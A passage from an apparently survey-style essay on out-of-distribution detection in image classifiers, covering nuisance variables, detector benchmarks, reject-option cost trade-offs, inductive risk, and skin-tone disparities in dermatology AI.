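| OpenImage-O | New classes from another source | 88.2% |
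| ImageNet-R | Known classes as art, cartoons and so on | 83.1% |
| ImageNet-C | Known classes, with blur, noise and other corruptions | 81.7% |
| NINCO | New classes, checked by hand | 79.7% |
| SSB-hard | New classes similar to known ones | 71.1% |
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs of known classes | 57.8% |

On average, these detectors separated art and corrupted photographs of known classes from the training distribution more easily than they separated the new classes in NINCO and SSB-hard. A user who wants to be alerted only to new classes would get many false alarms.

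### New objects in familiar surroundings

A nuisance can also make new things look familiar. Zhang and Ranganath, in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, studied inputs that belong to a new class but share a nuisance with the training data. A picture of a boat on a lake is such an input for a network trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds, if most of the waterbirds in its training set were photographed over water.

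If the network has learned to use the background, the lake alone may produce a confident answer of "waterbird", and a detector that relies on confidence will accept the boat. Zhang and Ranganath found that such detectors were worse at recognising these pictures as new when background and label were more strongly linked in the training data. Feature-based detectors were less affected by the strength of the link but often still did poorly, because the features recorded the background as well as the object.

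Their remedy for confidence-based detectors is to reweight the training pictures so that the background no longer predicts the label. If y is the label and z the background, each picture gets the weight

w = P(y) / P(y|z).

Suppose that half of the birds are waterbirds, half are landbirds, and 90% of each stand in front of the matching background. A waterbird over water gets the weight 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56, and a waterbird over land gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. The matching and non-matching pictures then have equal total weight, and the background no longer helps predict the type of bird.

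When the link between birds and backgrounds was weaker, reweighting raised the AUROC of a detector based on the energy score from 82.1% to 86.9% on pictures without birds. The energy score combines the network's raw outputs for all the classes. For feature-based detectors, Zhang and Ranganath also penalised the network for keeping background information in its features, which generally helped.

Information about the background doesn't always help, however. An earlier team gave it to several methods designed to cope with changing environments, including invariant risk minimisation, and found no clear improvement. Zhang and Ranganath point out that if each background forms its own environment, a network can do well in every environment without learning to ignore the background.

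Reweighting works only if someone specifies the nuisance variable z. When the data don't record the background, the outer border of the picture can be used instead, which worked about as well on the bird pictures. Nobody then has to label every picture, but someone still has to decide that whatever surrounds the bird is irrelevant.

Another of their tests shows how much the researchers had to decide about what counts as new. It uses photographs of celebrities labeled "blond" or "not blond", with the person's sex as the nuisance and bald people as the new class. Bald people are, strictly speaking, not blond, so one could say that the network already has a correct label for them. The researchers evidently read the labels as kinds of hair, so that neither fits a bald person. In their ethical statement, they warn that better detectors could help bad actors flag anything that departs from a norm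 those actors have chosen.

### Conditions that change for everything at once

A detector can also work out its nuisance variables while in use. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) consider a stream of pictures that mixes known and new classes, where the same change of conditions affects both. Fog on a road, for instance, blurs familiar and unfamiliar vehicles alike.

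Their method, DART, keeps two running averages of the features, one for pictures it takes to be familiar and one for pictures it takes to be new. It makes the initial division by the classifier's confidence. Each later picture gets a score that depends on its distances d_I and d_O from the familiar and new averages:

score = 1 − d_I / (d_I + d_O).

A higher score means a more familiar picture. For example, a picture at a distance of 2 from the familiar average and 6 from the new one scores 0.75. After each batch, DART uses the scores to divide the pictures into familiar and new again, then updates both averages. When fog moves all the features in one direction, the averages can move with them.

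The researchers applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, to both the known and new pictures. Older detectors that rely on statistics of the training data, including the Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbour methods, dropped to an AUROC of around 50% on the ImageNet tests. DART beat the earlier methods by at least 9.0 points on corrupted pictures and 5.1 points on clean ones.

This is a large improvement, and it did not require specifying fog as a nuisance in advance. DART in effect treats whatever the whole stream has in common as nuisance, and whatever divides it into two groups as novelty. That makes sense on a foggy road, but in a clinic where half of the photographs come from a new camera, the two averages could track the cameras instead of the diseases.

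The division also doesn't show which group is new. DART can mix up the averages of the two groups, so it regularly compares them with the pictures the classifier is most confident about and swaps them if necessary. The classifier's confidence comes from training on a particular set of labels.

### Red ink and black ink

A detector can miss an obvious change because of its colour. Anthony and colleagues tested 40 detection methods, with 3,795 combinations of settings, on seven benchmarks. The usual rule that near-OOD data are harder to detect often failed for small marks on a picture. A mark was easier to detect if its colour was similar to that of the part of the picture the classifier needs for its task, such as the lesion for the skin classifier.

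Skin lesions are, on average, a reddish brown. With the Mahalanobis distance, AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink. When the researchers combined black, purple and green ink into one group, AUROC was 77.0% for red ink and 63.6% for the combined group. They call this better detection of ink close to the lesions' colour the Invisible Gorilla Effect, after an experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

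The ink that the detectors missed lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 20 percentage points on photographs with purple ink and 9 points on those with black ink.

Only 22 photographs contained red ink alone, compared with 839 for black, so those 22 may have been unusual in some other way. To check whether colour itself was responsible, the researchers recoloured the charts that appear beside some lesions, keeping each chart's texture. Turning red, orange and yellow charts black lowered the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance from 96.7% to 93.8%. Giving the blue, green, grey and black charts the average colour of a lesion raised it from 95.4% to 96.1%. Both changes are in the expected direction but much smaller than the difference between the inks.

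Another experiment changed the training pictures instead of the marks. The researchers trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, where the heart appears bright, then added small squares of different brightness to the test images. AUROC fell by an average of 6.3% from the brightest squares to the darkest. When they darkened the hearts and trained new networks, AUROC instead fell by 4.3% from the darkest squares to the brightest. The squares were the same in both cases, so which ones were easier to detect as new depended on the features the network had learned.

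The effect depends on the detector and the layer of the network it uses. On the skin photographs, detectors based on features lost an average of 7.1 points when the marks had a dissimilar colour, while those based on confidence lost only 1.5. At one layer, the Mahalanobis distance detected red ink no better than purple or black. The researchers also chose the best settings separately for each kind of mark, which a clinic couldn't do without examples of the marks it would receive.

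### Why the detector misses black ink

Anthony and colleagues attribute the effect to how feature-based detectors treat variation. The Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to features that vary a lot in the training data, and colour may vary a lot among ordinary lesions. A large change in colour can therefore add less to the distance than a small change in a feature that varies less.

To test the explanation, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the features vary most and orders them by variance. They then measured how well each direction separated marks of similar colour from marks of dissimilar colour. Directions with more variance tended to separate the colours better, but the rank correlation was moderate (0.47), so variance alone is a rather unreliable guide to which directions carry the colour.

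One remedy is to vary the colours at random during training so that the network learns to ignore them. Designers often use such augmentation to make classifiers more robust, but here its effect on detection was inconsistent. Strong colour changes reduced the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 points but improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance for both groups of ink. With maximum softmax probability, AUROC fell from 69.8% to 58.4% for red ink and rose from 68.7% to 71.7% for the other colours, so red ink went from slightly easier to detect than the others to much harder.

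The researchers had more success by removing a few directions from the features before computing the distance. They took the five directions that best separated the two groups of colours and called the space they span the nuisance subspace. If the columns of U are these directions and F is the list of features, the new features are

F⊥ = (I − UUᵀ)F.

The table shows the AUROC for ink before and after this step for four detectors.

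| Detector | Red ink, before | Red ink, after | Other ink, before | Other ink, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 77.0% | 77.5% | 63.6% | 75.8% |
| FeatureNorm | 75.1% | 75.3% | 52.9% | 74.5% |
| NAN | 75.6% | 75.3% | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| XOOD-M | 80.8% | 68.5% | 63.9% | 61.0% |

The gap almost disappears for three of the detectors, while XOOD-M gets worse on both groups. Removing ten directions instead of five lowered the Mahalanobis distance's results to 53.7% for red ink and 59.4% for the rest.

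The success is a little puzzling. If the detector missed black ink because it gave these directions too little weight, giving them no weight shouldn't help. Ink of these colours may move the features towards the middle of the training distribution in those directions, which makes the picture look more ordinary overall. Down-weighting would then be only part of the explanation.

### Who decided that colour was the nuisance?

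The researchers used colour labels that they had added themselves. They measured the distance between each chart's average colour and a lesion's, and called the colours similar if the distance was below 90. Yellow, at 86.2, counted as similar, and white, at 100.1, did not. They used the charts to find the five directions, then applied the result to ink. A threshold of 85 would have counted yellow as dissimilar and might have produced different directions.

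Their decision is sensible because they want the detector to detect ink whatever its colour. They change only the features that the detector uses, so the diagnosis stays the same. But a dermatologist might want to know about a lesion of a colour never seen in training, and a detector without those five directions could be less likely to flag it. Tests on ink and charts can't show whether this happens.

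The original detector also had nuisances, since the Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to whatever varied most in training. Colour became one without anyone choosing it, because lesions vary in colour and the designers used a formula that divides by the variance. The repair made the choice of nuisances deliberate.

Pretraining can introduce such accidental choices on a larger scale. For instance, the features of most pretrained networks tested on Clevr-4 grouped its pictures by shape, and colour had little effect. Anthony and colleagues left models such as CLIP out of their study because their training pictures probably included these public datasets or similar marks. It is therefore hard to say whether surgical ink is new to such models.

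### How training labels limit detection

Long and colleagues propose a theory of what causes these blind spots. As training reduces a classifier's errors, its output should depend less on anything outside the semantic difference space, which contains only the differences that separate the training classes.

A linear classifier with k classes separates them using at most k − 1 directions in feature space. A linear skin classifier with the labels "benign" and "malignant" therefore uses only one. Psoriasis could differ from moles in many ways, but those differences would affect the output only by making it look more benign or more malignant to the classifier.

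An experiment with artificial data checked the linear case. A classifier was trained on four classes that differed in two of four dimensions, then tested on a new class. When the new class differed from a known one only in the other two dimensions, three detectors had AUROCs between 49.5% and 51.6%, however large the difference. When it also differed in the dimensions that separated the training classes, they scored between 73.2% and 79.5%.

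For non-linear networks, Long and colleagues prove a bound on how strongly the output f can respond to a covariate c. If the average loss is below ε, then within a suitable region of inputs

|∂f/∂c| ≤ 4ε / (p_m P k (b − a)²).

Here P is the probability that a training input falls in the region, b − a is the range of c within it, p_m is the lowest density of c in that range, and k is a constant that depends on the loss (not the number of classes). As the loss approaches zero, so does the response to c. The proof assumes independent inputs and a constant response within the region, and the researchers describe it as a conceptual extension of the linear case.

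The bound also applies only where p_m is above zero, that is, where training examples exist. If the training photographs range from dim to bright, a well-trained network should learn to ignore brightness within that range. The theorem doesn't cover how the network will respond to a cartoon if the training set contained none. This may partly explain why networks trained on ImageNet respond so strongly to art and corrupted photographs, which one might otherwise expect them to ignore, given the theory.

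To see what information the features contain, Long and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the features of examples labelled ID or OOD. The probe had an AUROC of 98.7% on the corrupted photographs of ImageNet-C, so the network had kept much information about conditions that don't affect an image's class. They suggest that training on ImageNet-1K may bring unintended factors into the semantic difference space.

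The probe also detected the new classes of SSB-hard easily, scoring 96.8%, but the best of the ten detectors reached only 77.2%. The features distinguished these classes well, but the detectors lacked the labelled examples that the probe used to learn which differences mattered.

Long and colleagues conclude that the test setting affects the results more than the choice of detector does, and their figures mostly support this. Averaged over the eight test sets in the earlier table, the ten detectors range from 77.8% to 85.1%. Averaged over the detectors, the test sets range from 57.8% to 91.3%. The lowest average is for ImageNet-V2, which contains ordinary photographs of known classes and should be hard to tell from the training data. Without it, the averages still span 20 points across test sets and 8 across detectors.

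Merging the ImageNet-1K training classes into broader ones also lowered both the best result and the probe's result on every test set. A network trained to make fewer distinctions kept less of the information needed to detect something new.

In some cases, however, the choice of detector matters just as much. Long and colleagues trained networks to recognise the style of a picture and tested them on infographics, a style missing from the training set. The labels matched the kind of novelty, so in theory detection should be possible. A nearest-neighbour detector reached 90.3%, but ODIN, which uses the network's output probabilities, reached 50.9%. When quick line drawings were the new style, ODIN reached 96.0%, while the nearest-neighbour detector averaged 53.9% and varied widely between training runs.

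## Can task performance decide which changes matter?

One possible test of whether a change matters is whether it makes the system do its job worse. People who disagree about whether a sketch of a dog counts as new can still agree on whether a network recognised the dog. Task performance settles some such disputes, but only after somebody has chosen the labels and decided how bad each mistake is.

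### Flagging whatever the model gets wrong

The dispute is mostly about how detectors should treat known classes in strange conditions, such as a sketched dog. One policy is to accept all such pictures, and the opposite is to flag them all.

Averly and Chao, in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023), argue that each policy makes an unrealistic assumption about the classifier. Accepting every sketch of a known class makes sense if the classifier labels all of them correctly, and flagging every sketch makes sense if it gets all of them wrong. They propose that the detector instead accept each picture the classifier labels correctly and flag the rest. This is failure detection, and it also requires the detector to flag ordinary photographs that the classifier gets wrong, which a standard benchmark would count as false alarms.

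They tested networks on ImageNet classes in unfamiliar styles to show that neither simple policy works. They used maximum softmax probability as the detector and set its threshold to accept 95% of ordinary ImageNet photographs.

| Network | Sketches labelled correctly | Sketches accepted | Art and cartoons labelled correctly | Art and cartoons accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 24.1% | 65.7% | 36.2% | 71.6% |
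| CLIP (ResNet-50) | 35.5% | 78.4% | 60.6% | 92.3% |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | 59.6% | 87.4% | 87.7% | 96.1% |

The ordinary ResNet-50 labelled only 24.1% of the sketches correctly, but the detector accepted 65.7% of all the sketches, so at least 41.6% were both mislabelled and accepted. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because networks confidently mislabel them, the same network labelled none correctly and the detector accepted 81.5%.

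In the table, the detector also accepts more sketches as the network gets better at recognising them. This makes detection worse if the goal is to flag every sketch. Averly and Chao instead want detectors to separate a network's correct answers from its mistakes, and the detectors usually did this better when the network was more accurate on unfamiliar styles. Maximum softmax probability was generally the best method for this, ahead of several newer ones. Higher accuracy did not always improve detection, though. On ordinary photographs, a ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe was more accurate than many of the other networks, but its mistakes were harder to catch.

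Failure detection still depends on how the labels are defined, just as the type of shift does. Averly and Chao point out that a label could combine style and class, so that "sketch of a dog" and "photograph of a dog" would be different classes. A network trained only on photographs would then be wrong about every sketch, even when it recognised the dog.

### When the picture no longer shows the answer

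Anthony and colleagues take a third position, arguing that some covariate shifts make the task ill-posed because they hide or remove the visual cues needed for a reliable diagnosis. The possible diagnoses haven't changed, but no classifier should be expected to generalise to such an image. They want the detector to flag the image even if the classifier labels it correctly, because the correct label may be a coincidence.

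Suppose somebody leaves the lens cap on, and the classifier labels every black picture "benign". If 80% of the lesions at the clinic are benign, 80% of these labels are correct. Under the rule f(x) = y, a perfect detector would accept the black pictures that were labelled correctly and flag the other 20%. No detector could do this, because the pictures are identical, and no doctor would want a detector that accepted most of them.

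The obvious fix is to use the probability of a mistake instead of the actual outcome. Every black picture has a 20% chance of being mislabelled, so a detector can treat them all alike, and most clinics would want them flagged. This also makes the policy usable, since nobody knows at the time whether a label is correct. But someone has to decide how probable a mistake must be before the detector should raise an alarm.

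Anthony and colleagues accept that covariate shifts range from harmless corruptions to marks that make the task impossible, and that researchers have no universal boundary between the two. For example, a pen mark may lie beside a mole, touch its edge or cover half of it.

### Does better detection make classifiers worse?

If performance is the standard, a system should be tested on both recognising known classes in new conditions and detecting new classes. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, found that several leading detection methods improve detection but lose accuracy on known classes in new conditions. These methods train a network to be uncertain about examples of new classes. When the researchers added slight noise to pictures of known classes, the accuracy of some of these networks fell by about 15%. All six specially trained methods did worse on shifted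 pictures than an ordinarily trained network.

They explain this with a theorem. Let G be the network's average loss on known classes in new conditions, and let L be its average detection loss on new classes. With K classes, L has its minimum, log K, when the network gives each class a probability of 1/K. The theorem then says that

G ≥ C − √(2(L − log K)) − 2d.

d measures how differently the available networks can behave on the two sets of pictures, and C is a constant that depends on those networks and pictures. As training makes the network less certain about new classes, L approaches log K, the square root shrinks, and the lower limit on G rises. For example, if a network can't respond very differently to a fox and to a dog in fog, training it to be less certain about foxes will also make it less certain about foggy dogs.

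When d is large, the right-hand side is too low for the limit to constrain anything. Zhang and colleagues reply that new classes are so diverse that some of them will resemble known classes in new conditions. Another limitation is that G measures loss, not accuracy. If a network gives the right class a probability of 0.4 and each of nine others less than 0.1, its loss is fairly high but it still picks the right label. The evidence that accuracy falls therefore comes from the experiments, and the theorem offers only a possible explanation.

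The conflict between detection and generalization may also be avoidable. Zhang and colleagues designed a method that uses a separate kind of uncertainty for each, and it achieved the best detection without the loss of accuracy. *Bridging OOD Detection and Generalization* (2024) treats them in a single mathematical framework, and its method was competitive with existing ones on both.

Wang and colleagues want classifiers to be robust to covariate shift and detectors to flag it. But a detector can't be relied on to flag the harmful changes. When Anthony and colleagues compared ink colours, the loss of accuracy a colour caused correlated only weakly with how well the Mahalanobis distance detected it (r = 0.39). They had only four colours, so the figure is rough.

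### Novelty in the world, the observation and the agent

*Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz et al., 2021) presents the most general attempt to connect novelty with performance, a framework that applies to any agent. An agent here is a program that receives observations and acts on them, such as a game player or a classifier whose only action is to return a label.

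The framework separates the state of the world, w, from what the agent observes, x = P(w). The function P stands for the camera or other sensors. A state of the world is a *world novelty* if it is sufficiently unlike every state that has occurred before:

min D_w(w′, w) > δ_w,

where w′ ranges over the past states, D_w measures how dissimilar two states are, and δ_w is a threshold. An *observation novelty* satisfies the same condition with a measure D_o and a threshold δ_o that concern only what the sensors record. An *agent novelty* is an observation that the agent itself treats as new.

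Something can be new in one of these three senses without being new in the others. If a new disease looks exactly like an ordinary mole in photographs, it is a world novelty but not an observation novelty, so the detector cannot react to it. Boult and colleagues call this an imperceptible novelty. If a faulty cable puts stripes across a picture of a familiar mole, the picture may be an observation novelty although nothing about the mole is new. This is a faux novelty. An ignored novelty exists in the world or in the observation, but the agent fails to treat it as new.

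These definitions don't say what makes two states dissimilar. Boult and colleagues let the measures depend on the task and the thresholds depend on "task and user requirements". They say that every task has infinitely many theories of novelty, one for each way of filling in the details. Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer (2025), in *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty*, merge the three spaces into one but leave the choice just as open. The measure may distinguish every kind of state, or the user may choose one that ignores changes irrelevant to the task.

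Boult and colleagues add a second quantity, regret, to identify the novelties that do harm. If ℓ(x, a) is the loss after action a in the observed state x, and a* is the best action available, then

regret = ℓ(x, a) − ℓ(x, a*).

A novelty with almost no regret is a "managed" one, whether or not the agent noticed it.

### Changed gravity and a sideways force

Boult and colleagues test these ideas on CartPole, a simple simulation in which an agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right at each step. The agent fails if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart moves too far from the centre. It sees the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed, but not gravity, the pole's length or the strength of its own push.

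Their agent chooses each push by simulating what would happen next, using the normal values of these hidden quantities. The researchers then changed the real values without telling the agent. They measured dissimilarity by comparing the results of the same push from the same position in the normal and changed worlds. By this measure, a change in push strength and a constant sideways force on the cart were both novelties, and both became more dissimilar as the change grew.

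The changes had quite different effects on performance. The agent balanced the pole just as well with a different push strength, and also with different gravity or pole length unless the change was extreme. Its predictions were wrong, but it still pushed in the right direction. A sideways force reduced its performance because the agent then often needed to push the other way.

This is a success for the performance view. The researchers were surprised that gravity hardly mattered, so they evidently hadn't built that answer in themselves. Someone guessing which changes to flag would probably have included gravity.

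### Does regret make the matter objective?

Regret is a matter of fact once the task and the loss are fixed, but the loss is a choice. In CartPole, it is 1 when the pole or cart goes out of range and 0 otherwise. A physicist using the same cart to detect changes in gravity would want only those changes reported. An owner worried about wear on the cart would want to know that the pushes had become twice as strong, even if the pole stayed up.

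Regret also depends on which actions are available. The agent pushes with a strength of 10, so a stronger sideways force will make the pole fall whatever the agent does. Every action is then about equally bad, so regret is almost zero even though the system is certain to fail. The cart's owner would surely want an alarm in this case, although Boult and colleagues say that an agent can ignore a novelty with zero regret. Adding "call a person" to the available actions can fix this. The regret of failing to call then depends on what a call costs.

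Another difficulty is that, as Boult and colleagues note, one can assign regret only after the fact. They also urge care in defining in advance what matters to a task, because a new state of the world may have unpredictable effects. A detector has to decide before anyone knows the outcome. It can estimate regret from similar past cases, but someone has to judge which cases are similar.

Boult and colleagues use the term "nuisance novelty" for a novelty whose world regret and observation regret clearly differ. For example, suppose an agent is scored on reporting changes to a second cart that it can't see. If that cart changes, the agent's world regret is high, but its observation regret is low because it did as well as any agent could with what it saw.

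*Human Activity Recognition in an Open World* (Prijatelj, Grieggs et al., 2024) mentions this definition but mostly uses "nuisance novelty" for a novelty that is irrelevant to the task, such as blur or the colour of a dancer's shirt. If a program still recognises the dance when the shirt is a new colour, there is no regret of either kind, so the shirt is a nuisance novelty only in the later sense. That sense is closer to the ordinary meaning of a nuisance variable.

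The later definition also depends on the user's purpose. In one of its examples, somebody has knocked over a camera, so the video is rotated. The program is meant to tolerate the rotation if the recorded activities are all familiar, but a security guard who relied on the camera would want to be told about it.

### The cost of a missed error

Even when people agree on the task, they can disagree about how much a mistake matters. Suppose a clinic buys a new camera, and the classifier's error rate rises from 0.5% to 3%. The clinic can accept the classifier's answers or send every picture from the new camera to a doctor. Assume for now that the doctor catches every error.

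If a missed error is as bad as doing 100 reviews, the detector should flag pictures when their error rate is above 1/100, or 1%. The error rate on the new camera's pictures is above this limit, so the detector should flag them. If a missed error is only as bad as doing 20 reviews, the limit rises to 1/20, or 5%, and the detector should accept the new camera's pictures.

| For 1,000 pictures from the new camera | A missed error costs 100 reviews | A missed error costs 20 reviews |
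|---|---|---|
| Cost of accepting them all (30 errors) | 3,000 reviews | 600 reviews |
| Cost of flagging them all | 1,000 reviews | 1,000 reviews |
| Cheaper policy | flag | accept |

The camera, the pictures and the error rate are the same in both columns. More measurement could correct the 3% figure, but it couldn't show whether a missed error matters as much as 20 reviews or 100.

The kind of error matters too. Suppose the 3% consists of 1% missed cancers, each as bad as 250 reviews, and 2% needless referrals, each as bad as 5. The expected harm of accepting a picture is then equivalent to 2.5 + 0.1 = 2.6 reviews, so the clinic should flag it. If all the errors were needless referrals, the expected harm would be equivalent to 0.15 reviews, and the clinic should accept it. A detector that flags whatever the model gets wrong treats the two cases alike.

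Doctors also miss some errors. If they catch a share r of the errors in the pictures they review, and a missed error counts as much as C reviews, flagging is worthwhile when the error rate is above 1/(rC). With C = 100 and r = 0.5, the limit is 2%, and the clinic should still flag pictures from the new camera. If doctors catch only 30% of the errors, the limit rises to 3.3%, and the clinic should accept the pictures.

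C. K. Chow analysed the general problem in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Chow's rule applies to one picture at a time. If a correct answer counts as no loss, a review as a loss of 1 and an error as a loss of C, a system should refuse to answer when the probability of its best label is below 1 − 1/C. This threshold is 99% if an error is as bad as 100 reviews and 95% if it is as bad as 20. Maximum softmax probability is the same rule with the network's confidence in place of the true probability, which helps to explain why it did so well in Averly and Chao's tests. They set their threshold by convention, to accept 95% of the ordinary photographs that a network labels correctly, and a user for whom errors are serious would set it elsewhere.

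The rule needs trustworthy probabilities, which a classifier doesn't provide for new classes. Its probabilities add up to 1 over the labels it was trained on, so it assigns no probability to "none of these". Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) centre their criticism on this problem in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A confidence score measures uncertainty about which known label to assign, which they argue is different from whether the input comes from another distribution. For instance, an ordinary but ambiguous picture can produce low confidence.

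Flagging ambiguous pictures is not a defect for a clinic that wants to avoid errors, since those pictures are often mislabelled. The serious problem is confident mistakes about new classes, and a network's features don't always help detect them. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and showed it dogs. Its features for cats and dogs overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 53.7%. The detector can't flag an error, however serious, if nothing in the network's features is unusual.

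### Can scientists leave the decision to others?

This is an example of what philosophers of science call inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. By this argument, a researcher who declares that a new camera "doesn't matter" has made a value judgement, whether or not anyone wrote down the consequences of being wrong.

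Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable each hypothesis is and leave the decision to the people who will act on it. This is better because the same hypothesis may bear on many decisions, and a mistake may have different consequences in each. A detector could likewise report a 3% chance of error and let each clinic apply its own limit, so the researcher wouldn't have to decide whether the camera matters or build that decision into the detector.

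Jeffrey's proposal is good practice, and it removes one value judgement from the laboratory. Rudner had anticipated it, and objected that reporting a probability of 3% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 3%. This objection seems hasty, because the clinic doesn't have to accept an exact figure. Suppose that it found 3 errors in 100 test pictures. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%, which includes both the 1% and 5% limits. The clinic can average over the possible error rates, weighted by their probabilities, and compare the expected losses.

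A stronger objection is that values influence the evidence before anyone calculates a probability. Heather Douglas argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that scientists face inductive risk when they choose methods and classify data, as well as when they draw conclusions. In one of her cases, experts looked at the same liver slides from rats exposed to dioxin and disagreed about which showed cancer. An expert who counts the doubtful slides as cancer makes dioxin look more dangerous than one who counts them as healthy.

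The clinic's 3% has the same weakness. Pathologists disagree about borderline moles, so the number of errors depends on whose diagnosis counts as correct. The figure also depends on which patients were in the test, and on whether the clinic reports one error rate overall or one for each group.

### Skin tone

Skin tone illustrates why that last choice matters. Suppose the 3% is an average over 1,000 patients. The error rate is 2% among the 900 with lighter skin (18 errors) and 12% among the 100 with darker skin (12 errors). If one missed error is as bad as 20 reviews, the limit is 5%, and a clinic that looks only at the average will accept every picture. Treating skin tone as a nuisance therefore hides that the error rate for patients with darker skin is more than twice the limit.

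*Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022) reports gaps of this kind in three algorithms, tested on photographs of lesions with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. All three did worse on the darkest skin than on the lightest. The best algorithm's AUROC for telling malignant from benign lesions was 72% on the lightest skin and 57% on the darkest. These algorithms are now old, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

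The clinic could instead treat darker skin as a novelty and flag all 100 patients. By the earlier calculation this is worth doing, since 100 reviews would prevent harm equivalent to 240, but that assumes each flag leads to a review. If a dermatologist sees the flagged patients the same day, they may get better care than everyone else. If they learn only that the program can't assess their skin and that the next appointment is in four months, the clinic has in effect denied them the service. The burden of flagging then falls on the patients, and calculating the total harm doesn't show whether it is fair for one group to bear it.

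Review by a doctor may also help these patients less. Groh, Badri and colleagues, in *Deep Learning-Aided Decision Support for Diagnosis of Skin Disease Across Skin Tones* (2024), asked 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors to diagnose skin diseases from photographs. Both groups were about 4 percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. Suggestions from an AI system made both groups considerably more accurate but widened the gap among the primary-care doctors.

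Better training data can make the choice easier. When Daneshjou and colleagues trained the algorithms further on their more diverse photographs, the performance gap between light and dark skin closed. After such retraining, ignoring skin tone in the detector is much easier to defend. Until then, the clinic must either accept more errors or send more patients away.

A classifier may need information about skin tone even if the detector shouldn't raise an alarm because of it. Inflammation that looks red on light skin can look purple or brown on dark skin, so the same colour can mean different things on different patients. Even if users name skin tone as an attribute to ignore, the detector may still flag darker-skinned patients more often because the classifier's predictions for them have lower confidence. The clinic will find this out only if it records skin tone and counts the flags for each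 group.

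## How can people tell a detector what to ignore?

After deciding which differences don't matter, people still have to build that decision into the detector. Measuring every attribute doesn't remove the need for this, because irrelevant attributes drown out the relevant one, as Reiss and colleagues proved for density-based detectors.

People can choose the features by hand. Hoshen describes a set of pictures in which the normal ones each show two screws, two washers and two nuts. The order of the parts doesn't matter, so one detector summarises each picture with histograms, which record how often each value occurs but not where. A picture with three nuts and one washer then looks unusual, but the normal parts in a new order do not. The same detector could not check whether each washer is next to its nut.

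People can also declare a nuisance by augmentation, which means making altered copies of the training pictures. In contrastive learning, a network learns to give altered copies of the same picture similar features and different pictures different features. If the alterations change the colours, the network learns to ignore colour, even if the programmer didn't think of this as a decision about novelty. Cohen, Kahana and Hoshen (2022) warn in *Red PANDA* that a network trained to ignore rotation may fail when orientation matters. For example, it could miss an upside-down bottle on a conveyor belt. A detector called CSI does the opposite with some strong alterations, training the network to treat the altered copy as a different picture.

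A more direct method is to label the relevant attribute, such as the car model in the experiments by Reiss and colleagues. In outlier exposure, people supply sample outliers instead. Both methods require some idea of what the anomalies will be like.

Cohen and colleagues think people often can't specify in advance which differences should count as anomalies, because anomalies are unexpected. But people may well know of some differences they don't want flagged, for legal or moral reasons or because they know their equipment. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose labelling only these nuisance differences.

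### The lawful bus driver

Cohen and colleagues give the example of a detector for traffic violations. Violations take many forms, such as speeding or parking in a fire lane, so listing them all is hard. Suppose that the training videos show only lawful driving, and that all the taxi drivers in them are women and all the bus drivers are men. An ordinary detector is then likely to flag a woman who drives a bus lawfully. They call such an input a pseudo-anomaly. It is normal in every way that matters, but its nuisance attribute, here the driver's gender, never appears with its other attributes in the training data.

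Their method, Red PANDA, needs normal training pictures, each labeled for the nuisance attribute, which here is the driver's sex. Existing records may contain the labels, or a program may be able to supply them. For instance, CLIP distinguished photographs of shoes from sketches with 99.97% accuracy.

Training starts from a network pretrained on ImageNet. The method divides the pictures into groups by their nuisance label n and applies a contrastive loss within each group:

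L_con = log Σ exp(sim(f(x_i), f(x_j))), summed over pairs with n_i = n_j.

Here f(x) stands for the features of picture x, and sim measures how similar two sets of features are. Reducing this loss pushes pictures of drivers of the same sex away from each other, but it never pushes pictures of women and men away from each other. Each group spreads out evenly over the same space, so the features of the two groups should have roughly the same distribution and no longer reveal the driver's sex.

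Features can be evenly spread and still contain little useful information, so Cohen and colleagues add two more losses. One makes the features of a picture and its altered copy more similar. The other trains a second network, the generator, to reconstruct the picture from its features and its nuisance label. Since the generator receives the label, here the driver's sex, separately, the features need to record only the rest of the picture.

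After training, a nearest-neighbour detector uses these features to score new pictures.

To test the method, the researchers removed some combinations of attributes from the training sets. Cars3D contains computer-generated cars seen from 24 angles, with the angle as the nuisance. The researchers left five car models out of training entirely to serve as the true anomalies. For each angle, they also removed one other model from that angle only, to create pseudo-anomalies. In SmallNORB, which contains objects such as animals and trucks, the nuisance is the camera direction. In Edges2Shoes, the nuisance is whether the picture is a photograph or a sketch, and slippers are the true anomalies.

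The table compares Red PANDA with DN2, a nearest-neighbour detector that uses pretrained features without removing anything. All figures are AUROCs.

| Dataset and detector | True anomalies against all normal pictures (high is good) | Pseudo-anomalies against familiar pictures (50% is ideal) | True anomalies against pseudo-anomalies (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars3D, DN2 | 94.6% | 56.4% | 91.6% |
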